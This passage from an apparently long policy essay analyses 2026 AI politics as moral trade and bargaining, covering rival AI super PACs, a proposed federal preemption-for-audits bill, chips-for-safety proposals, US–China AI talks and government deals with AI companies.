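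Even in New York, the two networks' spending may not have fully cancelled out, because the primary had several candidates rather than two sides, as gun control does. Leading the Future spent $8.1 million opposing Bores, but the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety. In his victory speech, he rejected both companies and promised to regulate them, as Rogelberg reports. Bores thought the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of Sledge's findings. If he was right, Leading the Future's attacks partly served Public First's aims, and Public First would have had less reason to pay to stop them.

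### Why the networks made no deal

There is no public sign that either network proposed a truce. One likely reason is that they wanted more than election victories. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) describes how cryptocurrency super PACs make small contributions to candidates who are certain to win, which rewards loyal politicians and improves the groups' record. The super PACs also depend on politicians fearing them. The AI networks followed this model, and according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026), they too spent partly to send politicians a message. A donor who wants politicians' gratitude or fear would lose both by agreeing not to spend, even if the other side also stopped spending.

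The networks also had unequal resources. NOTUS reported that Public First had pledged $50 million, half as much as Leading the Future. A dollar-for-dollar deal would have used up Public First's whole budget and left Leading the Future with $50 million to spend unopposed. Under Pelc's formula this makes no difference, because only the gap between the two sides' spending matters. In a real campaign, the first million dollars may have much more effect than the fiftieth, because it introduces the candidate to voters. If a side's influence grows with the square root of its spending in millions of dollars, the deal would increase Leading the Future's advantage from about 2.9 to 7.1. Public First would then have done better to propose that both networks halve their spending, which would have reduced Leading the Future's advantage to about 2.1.

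Public First could also have thought that each of its dollars had more effect, since most voters in both parties wanted more regulation. In that case it would have wanted Leading the Future to cancel more than a dollar for each dollar Public First cancelled. Leading the Future had little reason to agree while it expected to repeat the cryptocurrency industry's earlier successes. By the time the June primary tested these expectations, both networks had spent the money that most clearly offset the other's.

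The rivalry was commercial as well as political. OpenAI and Anthropic compete for staff, customers and investment, and both were planning to sell shares to the public, as WYSU (2026) notes in its account of the New York race. *Powerful AI Super PACs Are Dueling Over the Midterms* (Goddard, 2026) quotes the *New York Times* on the "bad blood" between the super PACs. *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in October Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, still saw a gap between the two companies on regulation. However, *OpenAI workers ditched their boss’ politics for Anthropic’s* (Pho and Waldron, 2026) found OpenAI employees giving money to the side that Anthropic supports. Brockman and some of his own employees were therefore funding opposing sides, much like Rebecca and Christopher.

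A truce between the two networks would not have covered Meta or Google. Meta was funding its own super PACs in Texas and California, and the two companies together supported another. A truce would also have been hard to check, because either network could have closed its super PACs and kept spending through groups that need not name their donors or through new companies. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million in gifts from AI companies and their leaders to super PACs and to such groups. According to Bot Mutiny, Sledge also found that Leading the Future had routed more than $30 million through newly created companies in Delaware.

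By autumn, Leading the Future was holding back money without any deal. Axios reported in *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) that it had $31.5 million in its main account at the end of June. Its network finished the campaign with just over $20 million unspent. Campaign-finance observers told Sledge that the industry had realised how unpopular it was. Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

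Ord calls this problem counterfactual trust. If Public First had offered in September to withdraw from a race in return for Leading the Future's restraint, it might have given up the race for restraint it was about to get anyway. The unspent $20 million could form part of a deal before the next election, but only if Public First believes that Leading the Future would otherwise spend it.

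## Exchanging state AI laws for federal safety rules

A dispute over whether states should be free to regulate AI drove the super PACs' spending. Accelerationists had tried to win it without a trade. Republicans put a moratorium on state AI laws into a large budget bill, but the Senate removed it in July 2025 by 99 votes to 1. The moratorium would have overridden all state laws written specifically for AI and, according to Bullock, replaced them with essentially nothing.

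In *A Preemption Deal Worth Making*, Leicht points out that child-safety groups, unions and safety advocates could all reject a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws because it threatened whichever law each of them cared about most. He expected them to agree much less about what Congress should do instead. Accelerationists who still wanted preemption therefore had a reason to seek one group they could satisfy separately, and the safety camp was the obvious candidate.

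### The terms proposed in autumn 2025

This was the "grand bargain" discussed at The Curve, a conference in Berkeley. Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump administration, set out detailed terms for it, along with draft legislation, in *Be It Enacted*, published in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional.

Ball's federal rules all concerned disclosure. Companies that spend heavily on AI research would have to publish how they test for and reduce severe risks. Companies whose language models have many users would have to publish a "model specification", a document describing how they intend the model to behave, with an annex on how they treat children. Ball used two thresholds because a company can be large by one measure and small by the other. Character.AI has a popular companion chatbot but a modest research budget, while Safe Superintelligence spends large sums on research and plans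 no product until it has built a superintelligence.

In return, for three years states could not pass laws aimed at AI developers on algorithmic pricing, algorithmic discrimination, disclosure or mental health. They could still regulate how therapists or schools use AI. Their general laws on civil rights, privacy and consumer protection would still apply, as would the common law, under which people can sue for harm. Unlike the restriction on states, the disclosure rules would be permanent.

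The safety camp would have made a temporary concession for a permanent gain, but that gain would mainly have been a national version of something it already had. Ball modelled the severe-risk rule on SB 53, a law California had just adopted, which makes large developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents. He noted that most frontier developers already write such plans.

Leicht supported the trade but thought these terms offered safety groups too little. The groups did not think SB 53 was in enough danger to justify risking their alliances for a federal copy of it. If, to use invented numbers, they value SB 53 at 5 points and would lose 4 points from preemption, guaranteeing the law makes up for that loss only if they otherwise see at least an 80 percent chance of losing it. Leicht thought the accelerationists would have to add something like light government testing of models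 before release, or modest rules that apply to a company as a whole rather than to each model.

He also said the safety camp would have to keep its demands narrow and accept preemption on more subjects than the federal law covered. It could not add clauses on present harms to please its allies, because accelerationists would then get little out of the deal.

This condition shows why the concession looked easy to make. Of the four subjects on Ball's list, only disclosure was central to the safety camp. Laws on discrimination, pricing and mental health matter more to the ethics camp and to children's advocates, so the safety camp could offer to give them up while others bore most of the loss.

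### Leicht's case for hurrying

Leicht's argument rested on a forecast that voters would worry more about AI as it entered their lives, but mainly about jobs and children, and that politicians would respond to those worries. Public anxiety would help the safety camp against accelerationists, since most anxious voters want some kind of regulation. But it would also strengthen unions and child-safety groups, which have their own bills and little reason to spend effort on catastrophic risk. Leicht thought safety advocates noticed that they were gaining on accelerationists but overlooked that both camps would soon have less influence.

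Leicht doubted that the safety camp could get its rules by attaching them to other groups' bills. A super PAC might be unable to stop a popular child-safety bill, but it could probably get an obscure clause about frontier models removed, and the bill's main supporters would not risk the whole bill to save that clause. They might stop inviting safety groups to meetings, to avoid drawing the attention of Leading the Future. He didn't expect the midterm elections to help either, because the next Congress would not meet until January 2027, by which time AI would be a more partisan issue and the technology would be more advanced.

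Even discussing a deal was risky, because if the talks became public and then failed, the safety camp would have shown its allies that it was ready to give up laws they wanted. Leicht therefore suggested that researchers with few ties to those allies exchange proposals first. Established groups would never have to endorse the result. They could express mild reservations in public while telling congressional offices that they would not fight it, much as accelerationists had eventually accepted SB 53.

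Leicht's forecast has held up only in part. Accelerationists did lose influence, and voters' anger about AI helped Democrats win Congress. But he saw no obvious way for catastrophic risk to become a more pressing political subject, and in April 2026 the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos made it more pressing. Bullock describes how Trump administration officials who had spent months dismissing such dangers began talking about balancing innovation and safety, and even about licensing models before release, as the government does with drugs. By June, members of Congress were offering the safety camp much more than Ball had, so a safety group that accepted his terms in 2025 would have settled for less than it was later offered.

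Accelerationists kept trying to get preemption without Leicht's bargain, but late in 2025 Republicans dropped a block on state AI laws from the annual defence bill. *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* quotes the Senate majority leader, John Thune, describing both sides as "kind of dug in".

### The Great American AI Act

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had supported the moratorium. Bullock recounts that Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat to join him on a preemption bill before he persuaded Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, who cited Mythos as her reason for joining. On June 4, 2026, they released a 269-page discussion draft, not yet introduced as a bill. Two more Republicans and two more Democrats joined them. In an op-ed quoted in DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the two sponsors argued that AI policy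 would last only if both parties wrote it.

Obernolte and Trahan's *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* places most of its duties on companies that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model using over 10²⁶ computing operations. These companies would have to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk. A risk counts as catastrophic if a model could foreseeably contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in one of several ways. The model might do this by helping someone make a biological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. The plan would also have to cover models that a company uses only internally, including the risk that such a model gets around the company's oversight.

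Every six months, a private auditor with a federal licence would check whether the company had followed its plan and whether the plan was good enough. Under the draft, a plan is good enough if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given how likely and how large each is. The auditors would therefore have to settle the camps' factual disagreement. For example, two auditors might both expect a model to bring $1 billion in benefits and agree that a disaster would cause $500 billion in damage. An auditor who put the chance of disaster at 1 in 1,000 would approve the model, because the expected loss would be $500 million. One who put it at 1 in 100 would not, because the expected loss would be $5 billion.

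A company could face penalties of up to $1 million a day for breaking its own plan, failing to hire an auditor or denying the auditor access. No clause clearly penalises a company for ignoring its auditor's recommendations. Bullock considers this a serious gap, but says Trahan's office seemed willing to fix it.

The draft also appears to make the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal centre that tests AI models, permanent. CAISI would license the auditors, evaluate American and foreign models and publish voluntary standards. The draft would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI, which now receives $15 million, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026).

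Bullock thinks this federal capacity is the main improvement on state law. xAI, for instance, complies with SB 53 by publishing a bare-bones safety plan, and California has no realistic way to demand a better one. The Commerce Department could set minimum standards for such plans. Illinois has passed a law requiring audits, but the companies choose and pay their auditors, and the state has no explicit power to write detailed rules for them. Bullock expects auditors there to compete for customers by being lenient. Under the federal draft, companies would still hire their auditors, but CAISI could revoke the licence of any auditor too close to the industry.

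In exchange, no state could "establish, continue in effect, or enforce" any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. States could keep their general laws and their laws on how people use AI, and people could still sue under state common law. State attorneys general could receive the federal audit and incident reports and sue companies for breaking the federal rules.

### A three-year deal with a slow start

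The two halves of the exchange would not start together.

| Time after the law passes | What happens |
|---|---|
| At once | States lose their power to regulate development; developers must publish a report with each new frontier model |
| Within 60 days | The Commerce Department sets up CAISI under the new law |
| Within 180 days | CAISI opens a channel for reports of safety incidents |
| Within one year | Large developers publish their safety plans and hire auditors |
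| After three years | Preemption, safety plans, audits and CAISI's authority all end |

California could therefore lose the power to enforce SB 53 up to a year before the equivalent federal plans were due. The audits would run for about two years. Ball's version was better for the safety camp in this respect, because its federal rules were permanent and only the preemption expired.

Ending everything on the same day has the advantage that neither side could let the other's half lapse and keep its own. Accelerationists who wanted to renew preemption would have to negotiate again, and so would safety advocates who wanted to keep the audits.

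Whether the safety camp gains depends mostly on what the states would have done in those three years. These invented scores compare the possibilities:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State safety laws stay as they are | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| State safety laws grow stronger | 2 | 4 | 6 | 12 |
| Federal rules as drafted | 1 | 5 | 5 | 11 |
| Federal rules that start at once | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 |

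If state laws stay as they are, the draft is a good deal for the safety camp. If they grow stronger, it is a slightly bad deal, though an immediate start would make it a good one. Leicht's forecast is close to the first row, since he doubted that public anxiety would produce many new laws on catastrophic risk. Bullock's is close to the second, since he regards the existing state laws as foundations and expects states to pass laws between 2027 and 2029 that would have been politically impossible in 2026. He also worries that Congress would find it easier to leave the federal framework in place than to improve it, despite the expiry date.

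### How much state law would go

Obernolte and Trahan may have intended a fairly narrow exchange. Trahan's office listed the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois as laws the draft would "federalize". It also listed two other California laws that the draft would wholly or partly override, one requiring summaries of training data and the other requiring companies to mark AI-generated images, audio and video. In the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026), Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, said that states would keep their ability to protect children.

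Bullock thinks courts would read the clause more broadly. "Development" in the draft includes setting a model's training objectives, adjusting it and deciding whether it is safe to release. No existing preemption law uses the phrase "specifically regulating", so judges would probably look to cases about similar laws. In those cases, courts have tended to look at what a state law does in practice rather than how it is worded. For example, in *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling meat from pigs that had been treated inhumanely, because the ban functioned as a command to slaughterhouses, which only the federal government may regulate. Similarly, a state law about selling chatbots could count as a law about developing them if companies could obey it only by retraining the model.

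| State law | What it covers | Trahan's office | Bullock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois | Safety plans and incident reports; audits in Illinois | Federalized | Preempted |
| California AB 2013 | Summaries of training data | Preempted | Preempted |
| Texas TRAIGA | Building AI to produce child sexual abuse material or illegal deepfakes, among other things | Not listed | Almost certainly preempted |
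| Colorado SB 189 | A milder replacement for the state's law on algorithmic bias | Not listed | Almost certainly preempted |
| Idaho's chatbot law and others like it | Children's safety when using chatbots | Not listed, but laws on use survive | Possibly preempted |

The difference determines who would give up state protections. If the draft overrode only the frontier safety laws, the safety camp would exchange its own state laws for stronger federal ones. Bullock calls this "one-to-one preemption" and predicts that most of the safety camp and many child-safety advocates would then support the bill or stay neutral. On his wider reading, a parent in Idaho or a job applicant in Colorado could lose protection in exchange for CAISI audits of Anthropic.

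### Who accepted the draft and who refused

The draft drew little support outside the group that released it. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman and the president of the safety group ARI, calling preemption a "generational mistake". He objected that existing state laws would become a ceiling, leaving states unable to respond to new harms while Congress stalled. The week the draft was released, ARI was already running advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan not to agree to a ban on state laws.

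Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, another safety group, praised the sponsors for working across parties and taking loss of control seriously, but he still opposed the draft. He argued that a national standard should protect people at least as much as it preempts state law, and that states had already done far more on child safety and consumer protection. Both leaders based their opposition on what states might do for families and consumers, not on the audits being too weak. Those protections are mostly outside the safety camp's own priorities.

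Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that unions, consumer advocates and House Democrats joined the opposition. The House Democrats' commission on AI said that the draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment". Bullock found this odd, since nobody had introduced a more ambitious federal framework for frontier safety. The complaint makes more sense from people whose main concern is something other than frontier safety. McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that most companies that merely use AI would have no new duties under the frontier rules. These companies include the employers, landlords and shops whose software worries the ethics camp.

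The draft's sponsors had tried to offer workers something. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* lists seven sections on worker protection and adjustment assistance. One would make employers disclose when AI was a substantial factor in a mass layoff and estimate its share of the job losses. The others would provide for forecasts, a forecasting prize, reports, updated lists of occupations in demand and a study of how a programme for displaced workers might operate. Workers who lost their jobs to AI would learn more about why, but the draft would give them no new money or training.

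Industry was divided too. Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, a technology trade group, told Roll Call that his organisation generally supported the effort but wanted changes to its "aggressive auditing regime" and to data-sharing rules that might expose trade secrets. A party that wanted a trade but hoped to concede less would respond in roughly this way.

In its March 2026 framework, the White House had argued that states should not regulate AI development because it is an interstate activity with consequences for national security, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. The draft set the same limit on state laws, which is what accelerationists would gain from the exchange. But the administration was sceptical of strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). Accelerationists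 would have to accept such requirements in return.

The sponsors also lacked the standing to overcome this resistance. IAPP's *A view from DC* points out that neither held a leadership position on their committee, and Bullock saw no sign that party leaders backed either of them. ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* reported that many observers did not expect the draft to get through committee or the House.

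### From June to December 2026

On June 12, eight days after the release, the government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it altogether. Bullock argues that officials will keep handling dangerous models this way, case by case and with doubtful legal authority, unless Congress gives them a proper system.

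That changes what everyone can expect without a deal. An AI company may well resent the audits if it compares the draft with having no federal rules, but they look more attractive if the alternative is that officials might abruptly take its best product off the market. The safety camp's position is less clear, because an administration acting on its own can stop a dangerous model quickly but can also lose interest.

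On July 23, House members from both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act, a separate bill drawn from the larger draft. It proposes audits and transparency reports for frontier developers (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). A shorter bill gives opponents less to object to. But the larger draft traded preemption of state laws for federal safety rules, and if the safety rules passed without preemption, accelerationists would get nothing in return. They would have reason to support such rules only if they expected something worse otherwise, such as stricter state laws or more orders like the one against Fable.

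By mid-September, House committees had approved 11 AI bills, but none had reached the floor (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The same month, ARI and its allies sent Senate leaders their letter on minimum federal standards.

Democrats then won control of Congress in November. In early December there was still no federal law exchanging preemption for safety rules, and any bill not passed before the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse. Democrats will decide which bills come to a vote, so accelerationists have little hope of winning preemption alone. President Trump can veto safety rules he dislikes. Each side will therefore be able to block the other's preferred bill, which gave both negotiating camps a reason to trade in the invented example of the three camps.

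### Moral trade or ordinary bargaining

The exchange that Ball and Leicht proposed is at its core a moral trade. A safety advocate would give up state laws she would mind losing only a little in order to reduce the risk of catastrophe. An accelerationist would accept disclosure rules he thinks mostly unnecessary in order to protect a technology he believes will do great good. The exchange also passes Pelc's test, since each side would rather the other shared its priorities.

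Much of the disagreement, however, is about facts. Ball wants states to wait because he thinks they will regulate too early and badly, and Bullock wants them to remain free to regulate because he expects the dangers to grow. If they agreed on what the next three years would bring, they might not need a trade. To that extent, the exchange is ordinary trade by Ord's definition.

Money and power also matter more here than in the example of Victoria and Paul. AI companies would save the cost of complying with many state laws. Leicht mainly argued to both camps that they were about to lose influence, which is a reason to settle regardless of their moral views. He also planned for established groups to object in public while quietly standing aside, as lobbies do, which would have kept their allies from knowing what they had agreed to.

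By the time the idea became a draft law, it was mostly interest-group bargaining. Obernolte got preemption of state laws and Trahan got a regulator, and both needed votes. It was at most a mixed moral trade, and only between the parties whose demands shaped it. The people whose state laws it put at risk were not trading, since nobody had offered them anything they valued more than those laws.

### Why there has been no deal

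The terms offered to the safety camp improved a great deal between Ball's proposal and the June draft, which added compulsory audits, daily fines and a much larger CAISI. ARI and the Alliance for Secure AI still refused, which suggests that the camp was not objecting only because it had been offered too little.

Timing explains some of the delay, because each side could hope that waiting would improve its terms. Safety advocates expected stronger state laws and a friendlier Congress, while accelerationists had a sympathetic president and a large election fund. But timing was probably not the main obstacle, since the June draft came out at what should have been one of the better moments to settle. Mythos had made federal action look urgent, and an election that could weaken accelerationists was five months away.

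The distrust that Leicht noticed at The Curve probably made people slower to talk. Distrust is a weaker objection to a statute, because one vote would both override state laws and enact the federal safety rules, and state attorneys general could help enforce those rules. Some distrust would remain about how officials would use their new powers. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department would run CAISI, has generally been sceptical of AI safety concerns, so a safety group could fear giving up working state laws for audits that he never took seriously.

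The best explanation is the bargain's effect on parties left out of it. Child-safety groups, unions and consumer advocates helped defeat the moratorium in 2025, and Ball's terms a few months later would still have restricted laws that such groups care about. The June draft might do the same, and this time the safety groups themselves cited families and consumers when they turned it down. Leicht had warned that any broad preemption would lose the safety camp goodwill among its allies. Even generous federal rules may not make up for that loss.

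Stated reasons can be tactical. Carson may have talked about families because voters care about them, while privately hoping for better audits next year. Narrowing the preemption clause would help show whether the opponents' stated reasons are their real ones. Bullock predicts that most of the opposition from safety and child-safety groups would disappear if the new Congress considered a bill that overrode only the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, and clearly left alone laws on children's chatbots and biased software. Accelerationists would then have to decide whether so little preemption was worth accepting an audit regime.

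## Deals with governments and between them

If Congress put a bargain over AI into law, the law would bind both camps in a way that their promises to each other could not. A government can trade like anyone else, for instance by buying a company's software on agreed terms, but it can also enforce trades between other people and order people to do things they never agreed to.

Center on Long-Term Risk's *Possible Ways to Promote Compromise* (2013) explains that when a state punishes cheats, people can make deals that would otherwise collapse. It adds that the punishment must be roughly proportionate, or enforcement may do more harm than it prevents. Governments have no such enforcer above them, so they rely more on checking each other's behaviour. The physicist Leó Szilárd pointed out that a country might even want to give foreign spies immunity, since only they could convince its enemy that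 it was not preparing a surprise attack.

A government can compel the other party, which makes it harder to tell whether a deal with a government is a trade. A company may sign because it prefers the deal to being left alone, or because it expects something worse if it refuses.

### Precedents between countries

Bolivia's 1987 exchange of forest protection for debt relief was a mixed moral trade, in which Conservation International gained by its own moral standards and Bolivia gained mainly in money. The weakness of such a swap is that the charity pays at the start, while the country has to protect the forest for decades.

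Since 2008, Norway has supported Brazil's Amazon Fund with payments that depend on the country's success in reducing deforestation. The payments did not always keep Brazil to the bargain, but Norway could suspend them, and did so in 2019, when deforestation was rising and President Jair Bolsonaro's government had dissolved the committees that oversaw the fund. The fund resumed work in 2023 under his successor.

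Pelc thinks that here, as with Bolivia, both sides may value the forest but the richer side gives it more weight. Brazil might still prefer Norway to share its priorities and spend more on relieving Brazilian poverty, so the arrangement meets his test for moral trade.

Pelc reads some trade agreements the same way. A rich country opens its market, and a poorer one accepts standards on labour, women's rights or human rights. Critics see these clauses as a cynical way to protect the rich country's industries from cheap competition. Pelc accepts that this happens but thinks at least some of the clauses express sincere moral concern. Both motives can produce the same wording, so the text of an agreement rarely shows which one led to it.

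The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, is the best-known exchange of technology for restraint. Countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and to accept inspections. In return, they get help with peaceful nuclear technology, and the five recognised nuclear powers promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's record is mixed. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. South Africa dismantled its bombs before joining in 1991. But India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. Because the recognised nuclear powers still have thousands of warheads, many other members think those powers have not kept their commitment to pursue disarmament.

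It is also unclear how much restraint the exchange produced, since some members never wanted a bomb and others gave up the idea because the United States promised to defend them. This is a large-scale example of Ord's problem of counterfactual trust.

India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. India was outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but the test showed that technology offered as a reward for restraint can help a country build nuclear weapons, and the same problem arises with AI chips.

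### Chips in return for safety rules

In *Chips for Peace*, the legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe (2024) proposes a similar exchange for AI. His model is President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech of December 1953, which used America's lead in nuclear technology to promote its peaceful uses and reduce its dangers. Under O'Keefe's plan, the United States and its democratic allies would regulate frontier AI at home, share the benefits with countries that would otherwise miss out, and use tools such as export controls to stop outsiders from undercutting them.

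A country that receives advanced chips can use them for medical research or to train a dangerous model, much as India could use its reactor for peaceful or military purposes. Access to finished models carries less of this risk, because the provider can watch for misuse and cut off a customer. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) recommends helping other countries get useful AI applications, partly so that they feel less need for their own frontier computing power. However, a country may not place much value on access it could lose at any time.

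Most later American proposals would exchange technology mainly for security and loyalty, rather than for safety rules. CNAS proposes continuing to build secure data centres with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, on conditions that stop either country from overtaking the United States in computing power. Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposes sorting countries into tiers, treating partners such as India, Israel and Poland more generously, and using chips as leverage for deals with countries that lean towards neither Washington nor Beijing. The safety camp could try to add audits or incident reports to the conditions, and a country already negotiating over guards and smuggling might not object much.

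How much the United States can ask for in return for its chips depends on what other sellers offer. Suppose a country values American chips at 10 points and would lose 4 by adopting the safety rules attached to them. If its only alternative is no chips, it accepts and gains 6. If it can buy weaker chips worth 7 points elsewhere without conditions, it refuses. The United States would then have to reduce the burden of the rules to less than 3 points or offer more. Relatedly, Carnegie warns that very tight controls would cut American companies off from major foreign markets.

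### The US–China talks

American policymakers care most about restraint from China, and they are least willing to sell chips to it. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Vincent Chow, 2026) reports that the two governments agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start talks on AI safety. They held the first dialogue in September during a round of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

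Later that month, during President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the two sides agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue*, 2026). The two governments' statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical except that the White House uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". By mid-November neither government had said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

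Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the two countries have not committed to slowing down. When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, Xi called for coordination to keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump spoke against global regulation.

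Bessent said afterwards that Trump and Xi had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xi and President Biden made a narrower statement in 2024, about decisions to use nuclear weapons.

So far this is closer to an alliance than to moral trade. Both countries benefit from a prompt warning about a runaway model, and neither has given up much to get one. The talks may also involve an ordinary trade of information. Former officials quoted by Chow think they give Washington valuable insight into China's progress and weaknesses, and Beijing presumably learns something too.

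A larger deal would require a concession that is hard to make. China would like fewer restrictions on chips, and the safety camp would like China to accept limits on dangerous AI. But *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the disputes over chips and export controls were still unresolved in Shenzhen, and CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists new American restrictions on AI chips among the main strains on the relationship. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rules out trading chips for safety limits in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He wants the United States to seek coordination with China on safety while keeping its export controls.

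Amodei instead proposes that both countries make the same kind of concession. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) sets out his proposals in order of difficulty. The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A harder agreement would require tests before release, possibly through a global standards body. The hardest would limit the speed of AI systems that develop improved versions of themselves. Amodei compares this to Cold War limits on missiles, which reduced the possible destruction but left each side able to deter the other. He thinks a country that slows from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would lose little strategic advantage.

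That is plausible if both sides slow down. But if one country slows and the other secretly doesn't, the loss could be large. Cheating may be harder to detect than it was with missile silos, which satellites could count, because a forbidden training run may look much like any other work in a data centre. Amodei lists verification among the main challenges, and Szilárd's protected spies would probably be no easier to arrange now than in the 1950s.

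### Washington and the AI companies

The US government can easily enforce its will on American companies, which raises the opposite worry, that companies may have little choice about the deals they are offered. In June 2026 an executive order called for a "voluntary framework" to give officials access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) notes that the order disclaims any licensing requirement. On paper, the order offered an exchange in which the government would get time to examine a model and the company would learn of any objections before releasing it.

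On June 10, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) described an essay in which Amodei argued that the government should go further and require tests for risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. Two days later, an export-control order made Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

According to Anthropic's account, quoted in Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, the order gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. The company said the demonstration it reviewed had found only a few minor vulnerabilities, all previously known, and that other public models could find them without the workaround. Officials may have known more than they disclosed. Either way, Anthropic did not agree to the order and received nothing in return. The government let both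 models return on July 1.

The order also changed what "voluntary" meant. Suppose a company would lose 2 points from early access, but if it declined, it would face a 25 percent chance of an order that would make it lose 20. It would then lose 5 points on average by declining, so it would do better to join. If the government could not issue such orders, the company would do better to decline.

The framework can still be a genuine deal. If officials would ban only models they find dangerous, whether or not a company gives early access, then giving it helps the company avoid an unexpected ban. If they are more likely to act against companies that decline, a company has little choice but to take part. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and Lawfare's analysis concludes that the result is a licensing system in practice. Outsiders cannot easily check how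 officials treat companies that decline. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reported in early November that the administration would not disclose details of the framework.

The accord that Trump and the AI companies signed on September 29 looks more like a trade. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the companies made voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The companies offered some restraint and kept their freedom from binding rules, at least for now. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to give the commitments legal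 force.

How much the government gained depends on what the companies would have done without the accord. Amodei had promised to give outside evaluators continuous access to Anthropic more than two weeks before the accord, and OpenAI had said it would do the same. Part of the accord may therefore have committed those two companies only to what they had already planned.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began as bargaining over terms. The company wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). If the Pentagon had then bought another company's model, the result would have been a failed mixed moral trade, with neither side wronged.

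Instead, the Pentagon went beyond refusing Anthropic's terms and penalized the company by designating it a supply-chain risk. The government argued that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, and a federal appeals court accepted this argument in September by two votes to one. In August, a court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

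The government has a legitimate concern, since an army needs to know that its equipment will work when needed. That is a reason to choose another supplier, but the designation also gives other companies a reason not to ask for moral limits. Those limits also matter to the ethics camp, which has long opposed mass surveillance but has no contract through which to bargain over it.

### Why companies cannot simply agree to slow down

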